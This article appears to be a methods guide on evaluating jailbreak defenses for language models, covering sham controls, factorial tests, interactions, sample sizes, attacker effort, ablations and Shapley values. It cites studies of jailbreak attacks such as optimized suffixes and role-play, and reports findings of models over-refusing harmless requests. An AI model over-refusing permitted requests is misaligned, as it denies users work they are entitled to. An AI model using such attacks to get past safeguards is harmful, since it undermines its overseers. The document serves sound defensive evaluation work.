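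Deleting the safety content is often a poor control, especially if the model learned to expect it in training. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that plays a person with secrets, each to be revealed only at a certain level of trust. Deleting the trust levels would give the model a kind of prompt it had never seen in training, so the researchers shuffled them instead. Only 10.6% of the secrets kept their correct level, but the prompt looked the same. Shuffling a safety policy would be riskier, because the result might include an instruction to help with malware, or the policy's many mentions of danger might make the model more cautious. A neutral guide in the same format is usually safer.

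Matching the format can be impossible with the available software. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a planned study of 680 runs to compare attacks with sham attacks. Every sham inserted the same 202-character maintenance note. Some of the real attacks inserted notes of 224 to 256 characters with different tags, and others changed the system without inserting text. The researchers could not fix the mismatch in that setup, so they canceled the study before it began.

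Even if a real guardrail beats a well-matched sham, the result doesn't show how the safety content works. The policy may have helped the model to reason about requests, or it may just have made the model more inclined to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports that safety methods meant to encourage deliberation mostly made models refuse more in general. It also reports that a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal state before any visible reasoning was written, could predict whether the model would refuse a request with a balanced accuracy of about 88%. Comparing over-refusal in the guardrail and sham groups helps to distinguish the two explanations.

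### What does not carry over from medicine

Unlike a patient, a model can receive every treatment for the same request, so the groups match exactly at the start without randomization. The tester has to start a new conversation each time so that one treatment does not affect the next. Replies still vary from run to run, so the tester also has to try each request several times.

A company that hosts a model can change it without notice, so test results may depend on when they were collected. Zhang and colleagues found that results could drift by up to 10 points between collection dates. Running all versions during the same period, in mixed order, keeps such changes from looking like an effect of the defense.

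Blinding is easier in some ways for tests of jailbreak defenses than for clinical trials. A model has no hope of recovery, so a sham isn't needed to preserve it, and a tester can remove every label before a judge sees the replies. But people who write attacks by hand may try harder against a system they know is new. The tester can hide the systems' names and assign attackers to them at random. A distinctive stock refusal could still reveal which system has the guardrail, as side effects can reveal which patients received the drug in a trial.

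The biggest difference between clinical trials and jailbreak tests is that attackers adapt. Unlike an infection, a person attacking a guardrail can study its refusals and rewrite the request. Attacks developed against the unprotected model may fail against a guardrail just because nobody has adjusted them. Suppose attackers get a week to adapt to each version, and success rises from 30% to 45% with no guardrail, from 24% to 40% with the sham and from 14% to 38% with the real guardrail. The real guardrail's advantage over the sham shrinks from 10 points to 2. Attackers need the same time, information and number of attempts against every version, including the sham, because extra effort against only one would be another co-intervention.

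## How does a factorial test divide the credit?

A factorial test tries a defense with every combination of its ingredients present or absent. Two ingredients give four combinations, which statisticians call a two-by-two design. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, describe a trial that tested two ways of preventing bowel growths. Patients received aspirin, a fatty acid called EPA, both, or neither, with placebos replacing any treatment they did not get.

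The team in the 40%-to-14% example tested only two of the four possible combinations: the older model without the safety component, and the stronger model with it. Suppose the team now tests the other two, using the same requests, attacks, number of tries and judge. The table gives the attack success rate for each combination, or cell.

| | Older model | Stronger model | Change from the stronger model |
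|---|---|---|---|
| Without the component | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| With the component | 32% | 14% | −18 points |
| Change from the component | −8 points | −6 points | |

Adding the component removes 8 points on the older model and 6 on the stronger one, an average of 7. Switching to the stronger model removes 20 points without the component and 18 with it, an average of 19. The two averages add up to the 26 points the team reported, and the switch to the stronger model accounts for nearly three-quarters of them.

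Statisticians call these averages main effects. In a two-by-two test they always add up to the total effect. If A(s, m) is again the attack success rate, with s for the safety component and m for the stronger model, the main effects are

component: ½[A(1, 0) − A(0, 0)] + ½[A(1, 1) − A(0, 1)],

model: ½[A(0, 1) − A(0, 0)] + ½[A(1, 1) − A(1, 0)].

When the two lines are added, the cells with only one ingredient cancel, which leaves A(1, 1) − A(0, 0). Without the averaging, the parts do not match the whole. Adding each ingredient separately to the old system gives 8 + 20 = 28 points, and removing each separately from the full package gives 6 + 18 = 24. (Shapley values extend the same averaging to more ingredients.)

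The mismatch comes from the interaction, which is

A(1, 1) − A(1, 0) − A(0, 1) + A(0, 0) = 14 − 32 − 20 + 40 = 2 points.

If the two effects added up, the full package would have an attack success rate of 12%. The actual rate is 14%, perhaps because the component and the stronger model stop some of the same attacks.

Main effects are a fair summary here because the interaction is small, but they can mislead when it is large. In the earlier case where a policy and an analysis worked only together, the four cells were 40%, 40%, 40% and 14%. The policy and the analysis each have a main effect of 13 points, although neither has any effect alone. Readers can see this if a report gives all four cells.

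A main effect may also not be the effect anyone needs to know. Kahan and colleagues warn that the average of a treatment's effects with and without another treatment does not usually reflect how doctors use the treatment. They ask researchers to state which effect they want to estimate before choosing an analysis. A developer who already runs the stronger model wants the 6-point effect, not the 7-point average. The average is more precise because it uses the data from all four cells, but it is a good substitute for the 6-point effect only if the interaction is small.

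### Points or percentages?

The component lowers the attack success rate by fewer percentage points on the stronger model than on the older one (6 against 8), but it removes a larger share of the successful attacks (30% against 20%). Which model it helps more depends on whether the effect is measured in points or as a percentage, so a claim that two ingredients reinforce or weaken each other needs to specify the scale.

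If the ingredients removed fixed shares of the successful attacks, the component would leave 80% of them and the stronger model would leave half. The package's attack success rate would then be

40% × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16%.

The observed 14% is worse than the 12% that adding points predicts and better than the 16% that multiplying shares predicts. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes the same pattern in lung cancer data. The risk was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the effects predicts a risk of about 1.5% for both, and multiplying them predicts about 5.8%. When two causes both have an effect, as the tutorial notes, there must be an interaction on at least one of these scales, so finding "an interaction" is not very informative.

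Percentage points are a better scale than ratios for deciding where to use a limited resource. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The relative improvement is larger in the first group, but the doses would cure five more people in the second group and only three more in the first.

A company might offer both the older model and the stronger one but can afford the component on only one of them. If each model faces 10,000 attacks, the component would stop 800 on the older model and 600 on the stronger one. If all successful attacks do equal harm, the company should protect the older model. If each success on the stronger model does twice as much harm, stopping 600 of them is worth as much as stopping 1,200 on the older model, so the company should protect the stronger model.

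Ratios are more useful for judging whether an upgrade makes up for the greater harm a more capable model can do. Without the component, the upgrade halves attack success. If it also doubles the harm per success, expected harm stays at 0.40 units per attempt. With the component, the upgrade cuts attack success by a factor of 2.3, from 32% to 14%, and expected harm falls from 0.32 to 0.28. In this example, the upgrade reduces expected harm only if the company uses the component.

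Ratios may also be better for predicting a component's effect elsewhere. If attacks succeed only 5% of the time on a new model, the component cannot remove 6 points, but it could still remove 30% of the successes. A Cochrane (2022) training presentation reports that ratios vary less across groups of patients than differences do. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) note in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* that other researchers have challenged the arguments for this view. A tester who has results from several models can check which measure varies less for a particular defense.

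A ratio depends on whether the tester counts successful attacks or failed ones. The component raises the share of attacks that fail from 60% to 68% on the older model, an increase of 13%, and from 80% to 86% on the stronger one, an increase of 7.5%. Counted this way, the component looks better on the older model, even in relative terms. Odds ratios avoid this problem because counting failures instead of successes only inverts them. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the attack success rate. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give formulas for interaction on all three scales. With no interaction on the odds scale, the package in the example would have an attack success rate of 15%.

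None of these scales helps much when almost no attacks succeed. According to the Cochrane Handbook, if a test records no successes with or without the component, the results don't indicate the direction or size of the relative effect. The measured difference would be zero whether the component was useless or excellent. The tester needs stronger attacks, or many more of them, to tell the two apart.

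### How many prompts does it take?

Each cell's attack success rate is an estimate from a sample of prompts. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value, is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent prompts. With 400 different prompts in each cell, 1,600 in total, the example gives the results below.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
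|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the stronger model | −19 points | 2.1 | −23.2 to −14.8 |
| Average effect of the component | −7 points | 2.1 | −11.2 to −2.8 |
| Effect of the component on the stronger model | −6 points | 2.6 | −11.2 to −0.8 |
| Interaction | +2 points | 4.3 | −6.4 to +10.4 |

The interaction has twice the standard error of either average effect, because all three combine the same four cells but only the average effects are divided by two. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times the data.

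Detecting an interaction can take far more data than detecting a main effect, because interactions are often smaller. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) bases the figure in its title on an interaction half the size of the main effect. It also shows that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and when it does, it overestimates the interaction more than threefold on average. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives total sample sizes of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 for three interactions, each half as large as the one before.

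The test would need about 14,500 prompts per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point interaction in the example. Few teams would find that worthwhile. A team can instead report the interval and consider whether any value inside it would change its decision. In the example, some values might, because they would mean that the component works much better on one model than on the other.

Medical researchers sometimes decide not to separate the effects of combined treatments because doing so would take too many patients. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* (Wolbers, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2011) describes plans for a trial of two extra drugs for a rare and deadly form of meningitis. The trial needed 750 patients to test whether the drugs together could reduce deaths from 40% to 30%. Measuring each drug's effect reliably would have taken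 about 6,000. A factorial trial with 1,500 patients could have been misleading, because if both drugs worked equally well, it would have been twice as likely to find a significant effect for just one of them as for both.

Wolbers and colleagues therefore tested the two drugs together. They considered this reasonable because the drugs applied the same idea, would probably either both work or both fail, and did not differ much in cost or toxicity. A stronger model and a safety component do not meet those conditions. The model could easily account for the entire safety gain, while the component may cause delays and over-refusal. Testers can also usually run more prompts, whereas doctors studying a rare disease have a limited number of patients.

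A stronger model can make the component's effect harder to detect. Walter and Belo show that if one treatment removes a fixed share of bad outcomes, the chance of detecting its effect falls as the other treatment becomes more effective. For example, detecting a 30% reduction in successful attacks with 80% probability takes about 610 prompts per cell if attacks succeed 20% of the time without the component, and about 2,800 if they succeed 5% of the time.

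### Jailbreak datasets are often too small

Most jailbreak tests use far fewer prompts than this. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some researchers test on as few as 40 or 50. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, which is too wide to detect most differences in the example.

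*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a factorial test of defenses for AI agents, estimates that about 250 runs per group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20%, and about 450 for a difference between 50% and 60%. The test used 40 runs per condition, which was enough for the very large effects its designers expected but gave only a 21% chance of detecting a difference between 0% and 10%. A finding of "no effect" from a test of this size is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

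Beyer and colleagues also reexamined OpenAI's deliberative alignment research, in which OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than other models at both resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal. They estimated from a graph that o1 had answered 232 of 250 harmless prompts in a public dataset and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered 222. If the two models were equally likely to answer, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. They accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because it also rested on larger internal datasets, but the public data alone could not have established it.

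In a factorial test, a judge that makes more mistakes in one cell than in another can create the appearance of an effect or an interaction that does not exist. On a public jailbreak dataset, an automated judge scored o1 as safer than Claude by 8.6 points, while human graders put the gap at 2 points. The judge had underestimated both models' safety, but Claude's by more. Adding prompts does not correct this kind of error, and it makes the wrong result look more certain.

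The datasets are small because some attacks require a lot of computation. GCG, which searches for effective character strings, runs its target model about 256,000 times for each prompt at its usual settings. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small samples are enough to show large effects. A team with a limited budget could run the most computationally demanding attacks on a small sample to look for serious weaknesses, and less demanding attacks on a large one to divide the credit.

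### The same prompts in every cell

The standard errors above assume each cell has its own 400 prompts. Using the same 400 in all four cells requires fewer prompts and is usually more precise. Some prompts are easier to jailbreak with than others, so a cell that happened to get more of the easy ones would look less safe. Sharing the prompts avoids this by giving every cell the same mix.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of a difference between two systems tested on the same questions:

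√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two systems' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results. If every pair of cells in the example had a correlation of 0.4, the standard error would fall from 2.1 to 1.7 points for the component's average effect and from 4.3 to 3.3 for the interaction. This is the same gain in precision as using two-thirds more prompts. The interaction would still have twice the standard error.

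The tester has to pair the results in the analysis as well as in the test. For each prompt, the tester scores a successful attack as 1 and a failed one as 0, then calculates

both ingredients − component alone − model alone + neither.

A prompt that works only against the original system scores 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The interaction is the average score over all prompts, and its standard error comes from the spread of the scores.

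Pairing the results by prompt could have changed the comparison between o1 and Claude. Beyer and colleagues treated the two sets of results as independent, although both models were given the same prompts. If the 18 prompts o1 failed to answer were all among the 28 Claude failed to answer, the models would differ on only ten prompts, all in o1's favor. Chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 tests. If the two sets of failures didn't overlap, pairing would make little difference. Readers can't tell from the totals how much the failures overlapped, so testers should publish the result for each prompt.

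Other chance features of a test can be matched too. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) used random keys to vary incidental details of each run. With no defense, switching to another set of keys moved attack success by 0.8 points on one model and 1.6 on another. When the researchers used the same eight keys with and without a defense, attack success was lower with the defense under every key, by 4.8 points on average. This confirmed an effect that a less sensitive test had missed.

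### Why repeated attacks are not independent

A test with 400 attacks per cell might use only 40 harmful requests and try each one ten times. A request that succeeds on the first try will probably succeed on many of the other nine, so the ten tries are not independent, and repeating a request adds less information than testing a new one.

For m tries on each request, with a correlation of ρ between tries on the same request, the number of independent results is effectively

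(total tries) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 400 tries are equivalent to about 73 independent ones, and even unlimited tries on the 40 requests would be equivalent to only 80. Similarly, in Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few tries per request, extra computation is better used on new requests.

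The simplest correct analysis is to average the tries on each request and calculate the standard error from those averages. Paraphrases and translations of one request also belong in the same group. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found typical evaluation software reported standard errors 40–60% too small.

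Attacks can form groups as well. Luo and Han's test of 19 attacks on 100 goals has 1,900 combinations but is still a sample of only 19 attacks. Its results could be precise for those attacks but predict poorly how well a new one would work. To generalize to new attacks, a tester needs to allow for variation between attacks as well as between goals.

Some testers set a model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero so that repeated tries give the same answer. Miller advises against this because, although it removes the visible noise, it can make the differences between questions larger and change the average score. Beyer and colleagues add that users do not normally run models at temperature zero, and that a model that looks safe at that setting may still give harmful replies at ordinary ones.

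Testers can also mislead themselves by making many comparisons. Four cells allow six pairwise comparisons, and the largest difference will often be partly due to luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison between the models, including those a user might want to leave out. Choosing the main comparison before the test reduces the need for such corrections.

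### More than two ingredients

Testing a defense that combines a stronger model, a written policy and an extra checking call takes eight cells, one for each combination of the three ingredients. Each added ingredient doubles the number of cells, but the total number of prompts does not have to double, because every cell contributes to every main effect. *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)* (2025) describes a trial of three ingredients with 176 people, 22 in each cell. Each main effect compares 88 people who received an ingredient with 88 who did not. Equal cell sizes also prevent the estimate of one effect from depending on another.

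Each new ingredient doubles the number of cells, so six ingredients need 64. Kahan and colleagues note that results from so many groups are hard to report and interpret, and that testing many interactions produces more false alarms. A fractional factorial test saves work by running only some of the cells, but it cannot distinguish certain effects from one another.

A test that runs only four of the eight cells shows the drawback. Suppose the team adds an extra call that does nothing, and tests each ingredient alone and then all three together.

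| Cell | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Extra call alone | 40% |
| Component alone | 32% |
| Stronger model alone | 20% |
| All three | 14% |

Attack success averages 27% in the two cells with the extra call and 26% in the two without it, so the useless call appears to raise attack success by 1 point. That point is half of the interaction between the component and the stronger model, and this design cannot separate that interaction from the call's own effect.

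A 1-point error is harmless, but a larger interaction would cause a larger error. If the component and the stronger model worked only together, the four cells would be 40%, 40%, 40% and 14%. The average would be 27% with the extra call and 40% without it, so a call that does nothing on its own would get credit for 13 points.

Running a larger fraction of the possible combinations is safer. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of an AI agent by running eight of the 16 possible combinations. The researchers chose the eight so that no main effect was mixed up with an interaction between two components. These interactions are still mixed up with one another. If the components are A, B, C and D, the test cannot distinguish the interaction of A and B from that of C and D. The researchers also ran the combination they predicted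 would be best based on the main effects, which was not among the eight. A team testing a jailbreak defense should likewise always run the exact package it plans to release.

Fractional tests suit early screening, when a team has many ideas and expects most of them to fail. They are riskier for finished defenses, whose layers often stop the same attacks and so are likely to interact. With three or four ingredients, testing every combination is usually worth the computation.

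### Matching computation

A factorial test assumes that the tester can add or remove each ingredient without changing anything else, but many ingredients can't be isolated this way. For example, if an ingredient makes the model write 2,000 tokens of reasoning about a safety policy, removing it takes away both the policy and the reasoning. The cells with and without that ingredient then differ in computation as well as safety content.

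One solution is to put a sham in the cells without the component. Another is to treat computation as a factor with two levels, such as 500 and 2,000 tokens, and run the component and its sham at both. The second design requires more cells but shows whether the safety content becomes more useful when the model has more tokens to reason with.

Matching the average amount of computation may not be enough, because a model might reason briefly about a recipe and at length about a suspicious chemistry question. A control that always got the average would have too little computation on the requests that matter most. The tester can avoid this by recording how many tokens the component uses on each prompt and giving the control the same number on that prompt.

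Tokens are a poor unit for comparing the computation used by models of different sizes. Generating one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters can write 3,500 tokens with the same computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses to write 400. This doesn't distort the measurement of the component's effect on either model, because that measurement compares cells that use the same model. But if the team claims that buying the stronger model is the best way to spend the money, the older model should get the same budget, perhaps to reason for longer or to check its reply several times.

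Ingredients can also overlap. In the test of agents that set up scientific simulators, two of the four components used the same program to check files. When one was on, the agent already had part of what the other provided, so the researchers could not fully isolate the other's effect. A guardrail and a safety prompt that contain the same policy would overlap in a similar way. A team could test the policy as one ingredient and the place where the model reads it as another.

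### Setting the attackers' effort

Attack success depends on how hard the attackers try, so the team needs to apply the same rule for attacker effort in every cell. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing results at either a fixed budget or a fixed success rate. The budget could be set in queries, hours of computing time, arithmetic operations or money. With a fixed success rate, the tester measures the effort needed to succeed on, say, half of the prompts.

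The budget can change the conclusion, even when every cell has the same budget. Suppose the rates in the example are for a single try, every prompt is equally easy to break, and tries are independent. The earlier formula for repeated attempts then gives the rates for ten tries.

| Attack success | Older model | Older model with component | Stronger model | Stronger model with component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
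| One try | 40% | 32% | 20% | 14% |
| Ten tries | 99.4% | 97.9% | 89.3% | 77.9% |

With one try per prompt, the component lowers the attack success rate by 8 percentage points on the older model and 6 on the stronger one. With ten tries, it lowers the rate by 1.5 and 11.4 points. The interaction changes from +2 points to −10, so the component and the stronger model now seem to reinforce each other, even though the defense is the same. Real prompts vary in difficulty, which would make the shift smaller, but a report that omits the number of tries is still incomplete. Testing with several different numbers of tries would show where the component helps most.

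The rule must also cover how the attackers adapt. An automated attacker should start from scratch in each cell, with the same attacking model and stopping rule, instead of reusing attacks developed against the original system.

An error in running an attack can affect the result more than either ingredient. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against a Llama 2 model without an invisible spacing token that belongs at the start of the model's reply, attack success fell from 91% to 63%. Models use different formats, so a team could easily make such a mistake with only one of its two models. The resulting 28-point drop would be larger than the entire gain in the example.

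Longer attacks also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes 1% of safe replies for harmful ones, a system that refuses all 50 attempts at a request still has about a 40% chance of at least one false success. Attacks usually stop at the first success, so they run longest in the safest cells, where these errors accumulate and make the defense look weaker than it is. Beyer and colleagues advise having people check the apparent successes.

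## What do ablations show, and what can they hide?

In an ablation, researchers remove or disable one part of a system to see what changes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, took the word from biology, where it means removing part of an organism, and used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had built speech systems from many parts and could not tell how much each one contributed. Ablation is now the standard way to measure this in machine learning, partly because it needs few tests. Testing every combination of parts in a five-part defense takes 32 tests, while testing the full defense and each version with one part missing takes six.

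Some systems stop working when a part is missing, so researchers replace the part with something simpler. For example, they could replace the language model inside a filter with a list of banned words. *AblationBench* (2025), which studies how well AI models plan ablations, also counts replacing or adding a part as an ablation.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that many papers propose several changes at once without proper ablations, even though a single change is sometimes responsible for the whole gain. Readers may then believe they need all of the changes. In one case, researchers had credited a series of improvements in language modeling to new network designs. A later study tuned every design equally carefully, searching for the best training settings for each, and a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

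Lipton and Steinhardt also warn that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". Studying a system's errors can be just as informative. For example, a team that reads the attacks that got past its defense might find that most were in Zulu, which a table of ablations might not show.

### Removing a part or adding it

Suppose a developer protects a model with two filters. Attack success is 50% with neither filter, 20% with either one alone and 18% with both.

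In a leave-one-out ablation, the developer removes one of the two filters at a time from the full system. Attack success rises from 18% to 20% each time, so each filter seems to lower it by 2 percentage points. In an add-one-in test, the developer adds each filter alone to the unprotected model. Attack success falls from 50% to 20% each time, so each filter seems to lower it by 30 points. Together, the two filters lower attack success by 32 points, but the effects measured by removal add up to 4 points and those measured by addition add up to 60.

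The results differ because the filters mostly catch the same attacks. If the system blocks any request that either filter flags, 18 of every 100 attacks succeed. Of the other 82, 50 would fail without any filter, 28 would trip both filters, 2 would trip only the first, and 2 would trip only the second. If the filters' mistakes were independent, each would miss 40% of the attacks that get past the other, and only 8 of the 100 would succeed.

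Both measurements are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer with no filter should expect either filter to remove 30 points, and a developer who already has one should expect the other to remove 2 more. The second filter helps more if the first is unreliable. If the first filter times out on 10% of requests, attack success is 23% with that filter alone and 18.2% with both, so the second filter removes 4.8 points.

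Removing both filters together would raise attack success by 32 points, but removing either one alone would raise it by only 2. With 400 separate prompts in each test, the 95% interval around a 2-point effect would run from about −3 to +7 points. A developer who tested only single removals could therefore find no significant effect for either filter and might conclude that neither matters.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every AI agent in a team has an identical copy. Removing any one agent changes nothing because its copy can still do the work, so leave-one-out gives every agent a score of zero. Partial overlap is more common. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that recommends AI models for a task, uses both a model's name and its description. Each helps considerably alone, but adds less when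 the other is already present because they contain much of the same information.

Parts that depend on each other produce the opposite error. In the earlier example, the policy and the analysis work only together, so removing either one loses all 26 points, even though adding either one alone gains nothing.

Researchers can also add parts one after another and record the gain at each step. *HyperSHAP* (2025) describes this approach for changing a model's training settings, but recommends testing all subsets of the changes instead to capture interactions. With the two filters, whichever the developer adds first gets credit for 30 points, and the other gets 2. A team could make its own filter look better by adding it first.

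### What the Shapley value means

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's gains among its members in the early 1950s. The method averages a member's contribution over every order in which the group could have assembled. Two filters have only two possible orders, so each filter's Shapley value is

½ × (50 − 20) + ½ × (20 − 18) = 15 + 1 = 16 points.

For two parts, this is the same as the main effect in a factorial test. For n parts, let v(S) be the reduction in attack success from a set of parts S. The Shapley value of part i is

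φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out part i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. The second is what part i adds at that point.

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, here 32 points, and parts that contribute equally get equal values. This makes them a reasonable way to split a bonus between the two teams that built the filters. But when a developer adds or removes a filter, the change will be either 30 points or 2, not the 16 points assigned to each filter.

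A part can also have a positive Shapley value even if the system doesn't need it. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this briefly with two identical models, either of which can do the whole job. Each has a Shapley value of one half, although the system would lose nothing if one were removed. *MinShap* (2026) deals with this by using a part's smallest contribution instead of its average, which would give each filter 2 points.

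Shapley values also depend on how researchers divide a system into parts. If the developer installs an exact copy of the first filter, attack success stays at 18%, but the second filter's Shapley value falls from 16 points to 11.3 because the copy now comes before it in some orders. The first filter and its copy split 20.7 points equally. A team could claim more credit by listing one component as two.

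Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Shapley values in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* to study which jailbreak attacks are most useful for making models safer. Here the parts are types of attack, and v(S) is how safe a model becomes when a developer trains it on the attacks in S or puts examples of them in its prompt. An attack's success rate was a poor guide to its usefulness. Optimized suffixes had the highest success rate against an undefended Llama model (62%) but ranked seventh for improving its safety, while role-play attacks never succeeded but ranked second.

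Zhou and colleagues also found that the attacks with the best individual scores don't always make the best set. They simulated 90 cases with 20 attacks each and rated each selection method on a scale from 0% (an average random set) to 100% (the best possible set). For sets of three attacks, picking those with the highest leave-one-out scores reached 36%, add-one-in scores 53% and Shapley values 61%. Building the set one attack at a time, always adding the one that improved it most, reached 85%. This method did better because it could avoid attacks that duplicated one another.

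In a test on a real Mistral model, the search found a pair of attacks that scored 0.85 on an index of jailbreak resistance and over-refusal. The pair with the best leave-one-out scores reached 0.64. The pair with the best add-one-in scores reached 0.54, worse than the 0.62 average of five random pairs. A team choosing the layers of a defense should likewise test whole sets of layers.

### Details missing from the list of parts

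An ablation can measure the effects of only the parts that researchers think to remove. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, showed how much this can matter in reinforcement learning, which trains a program (the agent) by rewarding good results. They compared two training algorithms, TRPO and its successor PPO, which both try to limit how much each update changes the agent's behavior. TRPO sets an explicit limit, while PPO uses "clipping", which removes the incentive to make an action much more or less likely in one update.

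Engstrom and colleagues found nine techniques besides clipping in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper had barely described or had left out. For example, the code rescaled the rewards and sometimes gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The versions of TRPO used for comparison lacked these techniques, so PPO's higher rewards, which many researchers had attributed to clipping, may have come partly from them.

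The researchers first tested four of the nine details in all 16 combinations, using two simulated walking robots. For each combination, they trained agents from five random starting points at several learning rates and kept the rate that worked best. Three of the four details had a significant effect on rewards, and PPO reached its best results only with all three. Testing all nine would have taken 512 combinations, too many for the researchers to run.

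They then ran a factorial test of two factors, the core algorithm and the code details, on three simulated robots. The table gives average rewards, each based on at least 80 agents.

| Core algorithm | Code details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

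The usual comparison was between the first and last rows, where PPO leads by 501, 470 and 220 points. Averaging the effects, as in any two-by-two test, attributes 408, 397 and 288 points to the code details and 93, 73 and −68 to the core algorithm. The details therefore account for more than 80% of PPO's lead on the first two robots and more than all of it on the third.

These averages hide large interactions between the core algorithm and the code details. With the details in place, switching from TRPO's core algorithm to PPO's raises the reward by 242 points on Walker2d and lowers it by 224 on Humanoid. Without them, the same switch lowers the reward by 56 points on Walker2d and raises it by 88 on Humanoid. Researchers who only removed PPO's core from the full system would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from researchers who only added it to the system without the details.

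Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice of core algorithm has little effect once the details are the same. That seems too strong, because with the details in place, the 95% intervals for the two algorithms do not overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid. The comparison also favored TRPO, because the researchers searched for its best combination of details but gave PPO the standard set. TRPO's lead on Humanoid may partly reflect that extra search.

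A jailbreak defense can have similar hidden details. Its code might delete invisible characters or shorten long requests before filtering them, and either step could defeat some attacks. If the team's ablations remove only the filter and the safety prompt, every version tested will still include those steps. A rival defense tested without them will look worse for reasons the ablations cannot show.

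### Unequal tuning

A team usually spends weeks tuning its full defense and much less time tuning the reduced version it uses for comparison. Suppose that changing the settings shifts the attack success rate at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten settings will then have a rate about 4.6 points lower, on average, than one picked at random. A team that tries ten settings for the full defense and one for the reduced version would, on average, measure that 4.6-point benefit even if the removed part does nothing.

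Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found this problem in research on metric learning, which trains networks to recognize which images are similar. Papers often claimed that new methods more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. But many papers had copied low scores for older methods from earlier papers instead of running those methods well. Some of the low scores seem to have come from a poor implementation. For the triplet loss, another classic method, that implementation set an important value to 1 when the best value was about 0.1. Most papers also used the test images to choose their settings.

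Some of the new methods also came with a capability gain. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50 but compared its results with those of methods that used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 matched 43.5% of car photos to the right kind of car, compared with 33.9% for GoogleNet.

Musgrave and colleagues retested 14 methods with the same network. They tuned each method automatically for 50 rounds without access to the test images, then trained it ten times with the best settings. On bird photos, the contrastive loss, an older method, scored 68.1%, higher than the other 13. The best newer method beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 points on retail products. Newer methods had improved on older ones, but by far less than their papers claimed.

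A poorly tuned baseline can still exaggerate the benefit of a new method. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a language model's parameters during training. Several papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual one, AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW twice as fast. After they carefully tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for their largest models, which had 1.2 billion parameters, so an ablation on a small model may overstate how much a component contributes in a large one.

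Giving every version identical settings does not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues found that the best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would put at least one optimizer at a disadvantage.

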